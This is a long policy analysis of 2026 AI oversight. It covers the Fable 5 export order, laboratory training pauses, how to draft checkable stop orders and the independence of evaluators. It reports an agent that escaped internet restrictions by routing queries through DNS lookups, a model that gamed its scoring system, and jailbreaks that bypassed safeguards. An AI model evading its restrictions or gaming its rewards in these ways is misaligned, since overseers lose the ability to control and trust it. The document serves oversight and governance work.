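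David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's side on X the next day. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises his post. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both the company and the government had got past the guardrails between the consumer model and Mythos's hacking abilities. The administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the administration "reluctantly" issued the order. He said that any bypass giving people the use of a cyberweapon was serious, and pointed out that Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

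The two sides agree that officials asked for the model's withdrawal and that Anthropic didn't withdraw it until the order came. They disagree about whether the company knew enough to fix anything. The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, a summary of press reports, says Amodei asked for more time and information, and Anthropic said that evening that the government had given it only verbal evidence. The company refused to suspend the model while it gathered more information, but it didn't quite refuse to fix the flaw.

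The public evidence favours Anthropic's view of how serious the bypass was. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the Amazon report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order.

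Some caution is warranted because Moussouris got the report from Anthropic, and the company ran the retests itself. The retests show only that the material Amazon extracted was commonplace. An attacker with more time might have got further with the same method, and officials could not easily rule that out on a Friday afternoon. Officials may also have had other evidence. Nolan relays a Semafor report that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the bypass. Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

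### How the restrictions ended

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. Tom Brown, a co-founder, later negotiated with Lutnick while Amodei stayed in the background, which reduced friction, according to Fortune (2026). On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. He also exempted the partners' and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for that model. He lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back online the next day.

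In the meantime Anthropic had worked with the government on a new classifier, which the company says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also interrupts Fable 5 users' harmless coding work more often. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the department's own experts thought highly of the safeguards that Lutnick had treated as inadequate.

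According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter of 30 June recorded three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but he set no criteria for doing so. The detailed terms are not public. Anthropic separately announced that it would give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, tell it quickly about significant bypasses, and supply staff and compute for joint research.

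After the models returned, Anthropic published a list of the hacking tasks its classifiers should and should not block, and a draft scale for rating the severity of a bypass from zero to four. The rating depends on how much the bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. A bypass that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero, whatever its other features. If Anthropic's retests are right, Amazon's finding would probably have scored zero, but Anthropic drafted the scale after the dispute and stood to benefit from that result.

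### Judging the order

Lutnick gave a legal reason for the order but not the facts that prompted it. Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that he cited the risk of military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries obtaining the models. He didn't mention cybersecurity concerns or Amazon's warning, so Anthropic had to infer what it was supposed to fix. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent him twelve questions, which appear in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026). They asked for the technical evidence and the criteria for restoring access, and they asked who would decide. Two of the four, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, later sponsored the July stop-order bills.

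The order's scope suited the legal tool better than the danger. A bypass is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign spy, yet the order let Americans keep using Fable 5. It barred Canadians and, as Rozenshtein points out, some of the researchers Anthropic might have needed to repair the safeguards. It also applied to Mythos 5, whose vetted users did not need a bypass. The stop became broader still because Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from Americans. An order to block all cybersecurity work on Fable 5 until the company had improved the classifier would have addressed the problem more directly, but a licence requirement for foreigners is poorly suited to imposing such a block.

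No official is known to have checked whether Anthropic complied. Customers could confirm that Fable 5 was no longer publicly available, but not whether foreign employees had also lost access or whether anyone had sent a copy of the weights abroad. The R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as goods with serial numbers that inspectors can track, and software has none.

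Amazon had conflicting interests. It is one of Anthropic's top investors and supplies much of its computing, so it stood to lose money from a shutdown, which makes its warning more believable. But it also sells its own AI models. Nolan cites a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on Fable 5. If that is right, Amazon was acting as an informal tester, without any published rules on conflicts of interest.

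The government also had a quarrel with Anthropic. Earlier in the year it had designated the company a "supply chain risk" for Pentagon contractors, after Anthropic refused contract terms that would have allowed any lawful use of its models. Sacks denied any connection between the quarrel and the export order, although the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. None of this proves bad faith, but it made an independent check more important. A White House official said that the administration had run Amazon's findings past the National Security Agency before the order, according to The Executive Brief. But Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the order itself had gone through no interagency review and had not needed one, according to S&P Global (2026). He said that it rested on the department's evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether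 his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that this was CAISI's job.

Anthropic could apply for a licence, but it had no right to a prompt hearing. The court challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, which had employees in Canada. On 23 June, the company asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case once access returned, so no judge has ruled on whether the department had the power it used.

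The order did not stop Anthropic's development work. The company could keep training the model and its successors, keep the weights, and let its American staff use both models internally. That was reasonable if the danger came from customers' misuse. If the danger had been a model acting on its own inside the laboratory, the order would have done little except cut off access for some of the people studying it.

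### When an order is mistaken

Officials can lift a mistaken order, as they did here, but they can't undo a successful attack on a power grid. That is a good reason to let them act on thin evidence, provided they then find out quickly whether they were right. It doesn't justify keeping the evidence from the developer, who is often best placed to test it. If officials had sent Amazon's report to both Anthropic and CAISI on Thursday night, they might have learned before Friday evening that weaker models could produce the same results.

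The mistake, if it was one, did harm beyond Anthropic's lost sales. The company had made the model available to hundreds of millions of people, and the British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using it. Politicians in France and Britain took the shutdown as proof that their countries depended too heavily on American suppliers. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that AI laboratories might become less open with the government. That would be the most serious harm to oversight, because officials learn about most dangers from the companies themselves.

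Companies also have less reason now to treat the government's voluntary arrangements as voluntary. Kessler told Congress that companies knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the June executive order. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. OpenAI did so without a formal order, so there was nothing for a court to review.

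A fuller procedure might not have brought Fable 5 back sooner. A provisional order under the Frontier Act could last 45 days, and Anthropic negotiated an end to the stop in 18. But the Act would have required Lutnick to find an imminent catastrophic risk before he acted and, if Anthropic had asked for a hearing, to show adequate evidence for it. Based on what is publicly known, he would have struggled to do either.

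## Writing a stop that can be checked

An overseer can check only what an order describes. If officials tell a developer to "stop the dangerous project", the developer decides which jobs belong to the project, and an outsider will struggle to prove that it decided wrongly. An order to end a named training run by two o'clock is easier to check, because anyone who finds the run still going at three has found a breach. The Fable 5 letter was fairly precise, but it dealt with exports, so an inspector could have looked for foreign users but not for the weakness that had alarmed officials.

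### Coordinated pausing

In 2023 two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme with five steps.

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to build a biological weapon.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar models.
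4. The first developer finds out why the model failed and adds safeguards, preferably under a third party's supervision.
5. Developers resume once they reach certain safety thresholds.

The pause would cover training, release, customers' access to similar models already on sale, and the publication of related research. Alaga and Schuett were less sure that developers should stop the research itself.

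The scheme depends heavily on the word "similar". Alaga and Schuett suggest comparing models by architecture, size, training data or compute, but they set no thresholds and leave that to later work. This gap is serious because two models of the same size can differ greatly in what they can do, and a rival that wants to carry on will choose a measure that makes its own model look different. The rival may also be unable to make an honest comparison, because its competitor keeps the details of the failed model secret.

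Competitors who agree to hold back their products may also break antitrust law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade. Alaga and Schuett warn that American courts may not excuse such an agreement even if it serves the public. They suggest that developers make separate commitments without discussing them, or let a shared auditor tell the other developers about a failed test. A government that orders each developer to stop would avoid most of this difficulty, because the competitors would not have made an agreement.

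### What the laboratories announced in 2026

The laboratories paused separately, and each described its pause in its own words. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a completed two-week pause in RL training on "our latest models intended for deployment". OpenAI gave no start or end date and did not say which models it meant. Because the pause applied to models "intended for deployment", its scope depended on the company's plans, and OpenAI could have continued an RL run on an experimental model that it didn't expect to sell. With full job records, an outsider could have listed every RL run in a given fortnight, but would have had to ask OpenAI which ones the pause covered.

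OpenAI also kept its "largest planned frontier RL run" on hold while it did smaller-scale training. It didn't disclose the planned size. If it had cut the run by a tenth and started it, an outsider could not have shown that this was the run on hold. An overseer would have needed the original plan and a size limit for the runs that could go ahead.

Press reports of the announcement differed on whether the pause had already happened. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, correctly reported a pause in "some aspects" of training, but Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety* described the pause as still to come, when it had already ended.

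The September pause was broader. After an agent in a training run got round its internet restrictions, OpenAI responded by pausing "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. If "with tool-use" applies to all three activities, OpenAI could have kept training those models on plain text. If it applies only to inference, all training of those models had to stop. The quoted statement doesn't give the broad definition or list the models.

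Reports also differ on how long this pause lasted. ANI quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, which puts the start on 20 September, the day of the incident. But the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) dates the decision to halt development to 25 September, six days before the restart. Both could be right if OpenAI counted from the day it stopped the affected run and paused everything else later. An outsider checking whether OpenAI had breached the pause on 23 September would have needed to know which date applied.

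Anthropic's unit of scope, the RL environment, was easier to check. An RL environment is the software setting in which a model attempts its tasks. On 31 August 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused "higher-risk RL environments on pre-release models for several weeks". With a list of the paused environments, an overseer could have searched the job records for any run that loaded one. But Anthropic published no list, no dates and no definition of "higher-risk", and some environments were still paused when it wrote. Nolan (2026) described this as a pause in "training of unreleased models", which would have been a much larger stop.

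Anthropic had also suspended outside cybersecurity evaluations of its pre-release models. This was the only part of the 2026 pauses that outsiders could have observed directly, because the evaluators could have confirmed that their own tests had stopped.

No outsider is known to have verified any of these pauses, and neither company named anyone who had. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay releasing Astra, its next model, but this doesn't show that the administration checked the delay. Anthropic planned for METR to independently review the incidents that led to its pause, but not the pause itself. OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors came more than six weeks after training had resumed, and thezvi quotes the company as saying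 that the first assessments concern alignment and safeguards.

Anthropic distinguishes between one company slowing down and the whole field slowing down together, and says that a collective slowdown should be "legible and verifiable". A company's own pause may not need to meet that standard while it is a private precaution, but it does once the company offers the pause as a reason for regulators or rivals to trust it.

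### Choosing the activities

A stop order can cover any of five activities, and a breach leaves different traces depending on the activity. Pre-training is the long first stage of training, before reinforcement learning (RL).

| Activity | A checkable wording | What could show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | No new model may train on more than a stated number of chips | A large job that runs for days; checkpoints of an undeclared model |
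| RL | No job may change the weights of a listed model | A checkpoint saved after the deadline; new entries in the scoring logs |
| Tool-using inference | No listed model's output may run code or trigger a network request | Logs of commands; traffic leaving the machines |
| Internal use | No employee or automated process may query a listed model | Access logs; recent code that the model wrote; staff testimony |
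| Related research | No experiments on a named method above a stated amount of compute; no publication | Job records; papers; changes to shared code |

A stop order needs to define tool use by its effects. Business Standard reports that after a proxy blocked the direct request OpenAI's agent made to a public chatbot, the agent sent its questions through the Domain Name System (DNS), which computers use to look up internet addresses. An order against any output that triggers a network request would have covered the DNS lookup, while one that listed browsers, search engines and code interpreters might not have.

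Research is the hardest of the five to include. Alaga and Schuett worry that developers who keep improving their methods on small models during a pause could advance suddenly when large runs resume. The worry is sound, but a ban on small experiments would be nearly impossible to enforce. Officials would do better to restrict named experiments above a compute threshold and accept that some progress will continue.

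### Models, places and weights

A stop order should name the models it covers, because "latest" and "most capable" describe different models from one month to the next. It can identify each checkpoint by its hash, a short code computed from the checkpoint's file. Changing even one weight changes the hash. Alaga and Schuett note that outside evaluators tested a different version of GPT-4 from the one OpenAI released, and they suggest that computing providers compare hashes to catch such substitutions.

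Hashes can't identify a model's descendants, because a few minutes of further training produce a new hash. The order therefore needs a clause on descendants like the one in the Frontier Act. If a developer alters a listed model, the new weights usually stay close enough to the old ones for a statistical comparison to show the link. A new model trained on the listed model's answers may have weights that show no link, in which case the evidence has to come from the training data or from staff.

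A stop at one data centre achieves little if the developer can move the job to a rented cluster. None of the 2026 announcements named a site or a cloud account. An order should cover contractors who act for the developer and every machine the developer owns, rents or borrows. Invoices and cloud providers' usage records could then reveal a breach. Alaga and Schuett add that cloud companies could write pauses into their terms of service and cut off a customer who ignored one, so a provider might enforce the stop as well as supply evidence.

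The order should require the developer to keep the weights and forbid it to copy, move or change them without permission. Storage logs and a second round of hashing could expose a breach, though not a copy made before the order arrived. The order should also protect older checkpoints, because a developer can't return to an earlier version of the model without them. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of RL on its Mythos Preview model after the model had begun to game its scoring system, and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. In a case like this, the developer should keep the later weights as well, because investigators need them to study the bad behaviour.

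### Safety work

Some work has to continue, if only to find out what went wrong. During its partial stop in August, OpenAI moved safety and alignment jobs to its new secure systems first. But safety work can also make a model more capable. Alaga and Schuett give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. They suggest limiting the data and compute available for safety research during a pause, and setting a threshold for acceptable gains in capability.

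OpenAI's September pause needed an exception for security testing, which its announcement did not spell out. More security testing was a condition for ending the pause, and The Straits Times reports that the company did this testing by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Such agents use tools, so if they ran on OpenAI's most capable models, the company was doing something it had said it would pause, though for a good reason. An overseer who found those agents running would have had no way to tell a permitted test from a violation. Requiring the developer to register each test before it starts would solve this, because any unregistered job would then be a breach, whatever its purpose.

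### Start and end

A stop order should give a deadline to the minute, with enough time for an orderly shutdown, so that a job record with a later time shows a breach. Stopping a run can take hours. The run that caused the September pause should have ended automatically, and when it didn't, staff were unsure whether to end it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert. A month earlier, OpenAI had described a rule for its most serious alerts: staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

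The condition for ending a stop is harder to write. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that laboratories need "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not a fixed delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She is right about the purpose of a pause, but somebody has to decide when the standards have been met. In September OpenAI told reporters that it would resume "only when we are confident" of additional safeguards, and no outsider can test a company's confidence. Its incident report set better conditions, requiring the company to confirm that the DNS gap had closed and to carry out further security tests, both of which leave records.

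Officials can write the order so that it lapses on a fixed day unless they renew it, and ends earlier only if a named official lifts it in writing. When the order ends, the public should learn of it the same day. During the three weeks in October before OpenAI disclosed its restart, an outsider who detected heavy training on its clusters could reasonably have suspected a breach.

### A sample order

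Suppose Larkfield, an imaginary laboratory, has 100,000 H100-class chips at one site. Its largest RL run, R7, has produced a model that attacks other computers. The order below takes effect at noon, Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), on 1 March. In the United States today, probably only a court could impose it.

1. By 14:00 UTC on 1 March, Larkfield must end R7 and every program that R7's agents have started. It must not restart R7 or begin another RL run from the same starting model.
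2. From that time, nobody may run an R7 checkpoint in a way that lets its output execute code, operate another program or trigger a network request, including a DNS lookup. This applies to staff, automated systems and customers.
3. An "R7 checkpoint" is any set of weights saved during R7, or any model made by altering those weights or training on their output.
4. The order covers Larkfield's own site, any machines it rents or borrows, and any affiliate or contractor working for it.
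5. Larkfield must keep all R7 checkpoints, logs and training tasks. It must not alter, copy or move them without the overseer's written consent.
6. Larkfield may run R7 checkpoints only for text-only safety tests, on no more than 1,000 chips, and must register each test with the overseer before it starts. Work on other models may continue if Larkfield declares it.
7. A senior officer must sign and deliver a declaration in three parts:
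   - by 18:00 UTC on 1 March, every job running at noon, with the chips and model it used, and every R7 checkpoint, with its hash, the time Larkfield saved it and the location of every copy;
   - by noon on 2 March, every person and automated account able to start jobs, open R7 checkpoints or change logs;
   - by noon on 4 March, every AI chip that Larkfield owns or rents, including idle and spare ones, with its serial number and location.
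8. The order lapses at noon on 15 April unless the issuing authority renews it or lifts it sooner in writing. The authority must announce either decision the same day.

The deadlines in clause 7 reflect how easily Larkfield could produce or tamper with each list. Its software already records jobs and checkpoints, so six hours is enough to list them, and a longer deadline would mainly give someone time to alter the records. The chips sit in roughly 12,500 servers, eight to a server, and staff may have to reconcile the inventory by hand, which would take longer. The overseer can also use the list of people to decide whom to interview.

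A signed declaration that lists the project's chips limits what an overseer has to prove. If the overseer discovers 2,000 unlisted chips in a rented building, the omission is already a breach, whereas without a declaration the overseer would have to prove what ran on them. The overseer can use chip counts and power readings to check whether the declaration is true.

The limit of 1,000 chips keeps the exception small. If each chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a plausible rate for training, 1,000 chips would need about eight years to reach 10^26 operations, the Frontier Act's threshold for a frontier model. But improving an existing model takes far less compute, so the overseer still needs the register of tests.

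Larkfield could obey every clause and still apply R7's training methods to a different starting model. A ban on "similar" runs would bring back the problem that Alaga and Schuett left open, and a ban on runs "intended" to reproduce R7 would depend on Larkfield's account of its intentions. It would be more practical to also require 48 hours' notice of any new RL run on more than, say, 5,000 chips, so that the authority has time to decide whether to extend the order to that run.

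## Choosing the overseer and keeping it independent

The Larkfield order leaves open who the overseer should be. Six kinds of body could do the job, but those with legal powers tend to have too few people who understand frontier models. Most outsiders who do understand them work for bodies that a developer can turn away.

| Overseer | Power to compel | Knowledge of frontier models | Main threat to independence | Capacity |
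|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's own staff | Yes, within the statute | Limited; regulators often hire outside experts | Political pressure; later jobs in industry | Permanent staff, but slow hiring |
| Public institutes (UK AISI, US CAISI) | None | High | Political pressure; need for developers' goodwill | UK: over 100 technical staff |
| Licensed private verifiers | Depends on the law that licenses them | Unproven | Fees from the developers they assess | Still to be built |
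| Nonprofit evaluators (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce) | None | High | Need for the next invitation; personal ties | Teams of about six |
| Large consultancies | None | Mixed | Other business with the developer | Very large |
| Court-appointed monitors | Yes, through the judge | Depends on the experts they hire | Few, if the judge controls the appointment | One case at a time |

### Powers and invitations

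The European Commission can fine a developer that withholds documents or access to a model. But it lacks some of the expertise it needs, and METR has a contract to advise the Commission's AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of a model.

Government institutes have no comparable powers. In April 2026, testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safeguards, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that companies are not obliged to listen to AISI or its American counterpart, CAISI.

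A foreign institute also needs permission from the developer's government. The Trump administration had blocked the transfer of American models to AISI, and lifted the block about a month after the White House accord, according to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*. The institutes' joint efforts don't give them any authority over developers either. Their International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which used to have "safety" in its name, now focuses on the science of evaluation.

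Nonprofits and consultancies work by contract, and a small evaluator has little power over the terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra before its release but got four. According to the voluntary standard SecureBio follows, an evaluator often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal mandate would change this.

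Court-appointed monitors have no power of their own but can report an obstructive company to the judge. In 2013, a federal judge found that Apple had conspired to fix e-book prices and appointed a lawyer, Michael Bromwich, to monitor its compliance with antitrust law. Apple, which had to pay him, objected to his rate of $1,100 an hour and asked the court to remove him, but the judge refused and an appeals court upheld her decision. A similar monitor could oversee a stop at an AI laboratory if the judge also allowed the monitor to hire engineers.

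### People and money

METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, nevertheless said it was struggling to hire enough researchers. METR has placed six researchers inside Anthropic and Apollo has six at OpenAI, while each laboratory employs thousands of people. Fathom's chief executive, speaking to NPR, estimated that a few dozen organisations worldwide do outside evaluation.

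Laboratories also hire away the people who might oversee them. According to Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, the median American professor of philosophy, political science or economics earns between $80,000 and $124,000, and an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. He adds that access may attract experts even more than money does, because so much of what matters happens inside the companies. Raising overseers' salaries would therefore solve only part of the problem, but giving oversight bodies good access might also help them recruit.

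An overseer must also be able to protect what it learns. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR (2026) used to run public models, and later attackers systematically probed its servers. METR believes they got no sensitive information either time. An evaluator with records from several laboratories would be a more attractive target than one that tests only public models, and a team of a few dozen may struggle to defend itself against a foreign intelligence service.

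### Five questions about independence

Outsiders can inspect an overseer's contracts, accounts and staff records more easily than they can judge its character. Five questions cover most of what they need to know.

1. Who selected the overseer?
2. Who pays it, and could the payment depend on its findings?
3. What other business does it, or its parent company, do with the developer?
4. Do its staff own shares in the developer, and how soon may they take a job there?
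5. Who can dismiss it, and on what grounds?

The third question comes from experience in accounting. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services to it. Koivula and Tlaie argue that Andersen overlooked signs of fraud because it didn't want to upset a valuable client. They also warn about assessors that depend on one company for most of their contracts, and about former laboratory employees who still own shares they can't yet sell.

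A complete ban on staff moving between developers and assessors would exclude most of the competent people. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she founded METR. It would be more sensible to make assessors disclose their past jobs, keep anyone who still holds shares in the developer off the team, and bar assessors from joining the developer for a year or two afterwards. A developer might sometimes prefer to buy the whole assessing organisation. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, now one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, according to a press report relayed by thezvi, but Goodfire turned it down.

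Developers' own security rules can make an overseer less independent. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* says one measure under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but if the ban applied to whole organisations and not just to individuals, a small evaluator would have only one client and lose the chance to compare developers. Being able to make such comparisons is one of METR's main advantages. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR studied internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report.

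### Anthropic and Accenture

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty will evaluate Anthropic's models, assess their alignment and try to break their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) gives as one reason for the choice that Accenture has deployed AI in many industries and can apply what it knows about business use to the tests. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Spread evenly, the combined minimum would be $200 million every six months, almost three times what METR raised in its record half-year.

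Anthropic acknowledged that nobody has set standards for embedded evaluators or settled how to fund them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly because of the "importance and urgency of this work", but wants pooled or government funding in the long run. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Accenture may work with other developers and that Anthropic planned to add more evaluators within weeks.

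The two companies were already business partners. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced an Accenture Anthropic Business Group, training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff, and a joint product to help companies adopt Claude Code, its programming tool. They also agreed to invest together in a centre at Accenture for designing new AI products. NPR reported that the press releases about the evaluation work didn't mention the possible conflict of interest.

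More than 100 AI researchers published an open letter on the day of the Accenture announcement, and the number of signatories later passed 200. They wanted embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". Their minimum conditions were that frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, that the evaluator should have no "other significant commercial business with them", and that no payment should depend on its findings. Accenture fails the second condition. Nothing public suggests that it fails the other two. Anthropic both selected Accenture and pays it, but these conditions allow that.

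The conflict is serious. Accenture earns fees by helping businesses adopt Claude, so a damning report from its subsidiary Faculty could reduce its sales. Accenture has a similar partnership with OpenAI, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). That makes it less dependent on Anthropic but gives it a stake in the reputation of both laboratories. Accenture has some reason to look for faults, because its clients will blame it if Claude damages their businesses. This gives it a reason to tell Anthropic about a fault privately, but not necessarily to publish it.

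Anthropic would have had trouble finding a large consultancy without such ties. Bain became a top-tier partner in August and is making Claude available to its 19,000 employees, according to Anthropic's *Bain & Company joins the Claude Partner Network* (2026). Deloitte is listed among Anthropic's *Service partners*. If developers follow the open letter strictly, they will have to rely mostly on nonprofits and specialist firms, at least until governments hire more people, and this would slow the work down. For routine tests of safeguards, which another team can repeat, Accenture's size may justify the conflict of interest. Accenture is a poor choice for confirming that Anthropic has obeyed a stop, because outsiders would have to take Accenture's word for it.

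### An evaluator that refuses payment

METR takes no payment from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Anthropic said in September that it was discussing embedded work that METR would fund. By October, Anthropic had given six METR researchers access close to that of its own employees, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

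Refusing money removes only some of the pressure. METR gets a large amount of free computing on the companies' models. It has disclosed that this and its work on non-public models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. It shares a research centre with some AI laboratory staff, and some people who worked on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. David Sacks has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay written from a campaigner's point of view, makes the broader charge that evaluation organisations claim to be independent of AI companies when they aren't.

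METR's account of the Hugging Face investigation gives the critics some support. METR and Redwood Research said they were worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They stood by their findings and, to their credit, disclosed the pressure. But even an evaluator that takes no fee will want to be invited again if it works by invitation.

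Free computing is the easiest of these ties to fix. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, also refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives but accepts credits for using their models from six companies, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). If the law required every developer to supply such credits, evaluators would not depend on developers' goodwill to get them. The EU's Code of Practice already goes some way towards this, since developers of models that could pose systemic risks need to give external evaluators free access for testing (Fortune, 2026).

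### Licensing the verifiers

Legislators have tried several ways of deciding who is competent to audit. California's SB 813 would have required a private body seeking designation to give the attorney general a plan for assessing models. The attorney general could have revoked the designation if the body lost its independence from the industry, if its methods became obsolete or if a model it had certified caused serious harm. Supporters, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, argued in a letter published by Fathom that this design could adapt as the technology changed.

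Another California bill from 2025, AB 1405, would have had AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also have taken complaints about misconduct. This was closer to registration than licensing, because enrolment alone would not have shown that an auditor was competent.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which will require large developers to have independent audits from 2028. That leaves would-be auditors a little over a year to recruit. The federal Frontier Act would require licensed assessors to refer imminent catastrophic risks. This would help their independence, because they would have an obligation to the government as well as to the developer. Some developers also seem to want official involvement. Hashim reports that Google called in June for audits of frontier models under government oversight.

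### Competition and leniency

Supporters of the Frontier Act see competition among verifiers as an advantage. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the bill would create a market for independent verification and attract engineers, cybersecurity researchers and eventually insurers. Competing verifiers might improve their methods faster than a government agency would, and a mistake by one of them wouldn't disable the whole system. Germany's TÜV inspection bodies began similarly. Koivula and Tlaie recount that after a brewery's boiler exploded in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. Because the association insured the boilers, it stood to lose money if its inspectors were careless. AI verifiers would have less reason to be strict, because none could cover the cost of a catastrophe.

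If developers choose and pay their verifiers, the lenient ones will tend to get the work. American banking had this problem before the 2008 crisis, when some lenders could choose their regulator by switching charter type. In 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which relied on fees from the firms it supervised. Washington Mutual, the largest of those firms, supplied at least 12 per cent of the agency's revenue. Senate investigators found that the agency had identified serious problems at the bank for years and done little to make it fix them. The bank failed in 2008, and Congress voted in 2010 to abolish the agency.

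The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other engineers repeat some measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

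The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which one mattered most. It also concerned something that a second engineer could measure again, whereas two good AI evaluation teams may repeat the same test and still disagree about whether a model is safe. Even so, the results suggest that governments can use competing verifiers if the developer no longer chooses or directly pays them. An official could assign each job at random among the licensed verifiers with the right expertise, and fund the work from a compulsory levy on developers. A voluntary pool would be weaker, because the largest contributor could threaten to leave.

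### Resident inspectors and bank examiners

Anthropic has compared METR's position to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. The comparison holds for access, but bank inspectors work for the government, and a bank can't refuse to have them back.

Nuclear power has a similar system. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at almost every operating plant and moves each one after at most seven years. The plant has to give them free office space, and industry fees fund most of the commission's budget. Industry money does less harm here than it would in a private contract, because the commission hires, pays and dismisses the inspectors and the plant has no say.

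Seven years would be too long for an inspector to stay at an AI laboratory, where they might work beside the same few hundred researchers every day. But new inspectors need months to learn a laboratory's internal tools, so replacing the whole team each year would waste much of its time. Replacing half the team each year would limit friendships with researchers and still leave someone who knew the systems.

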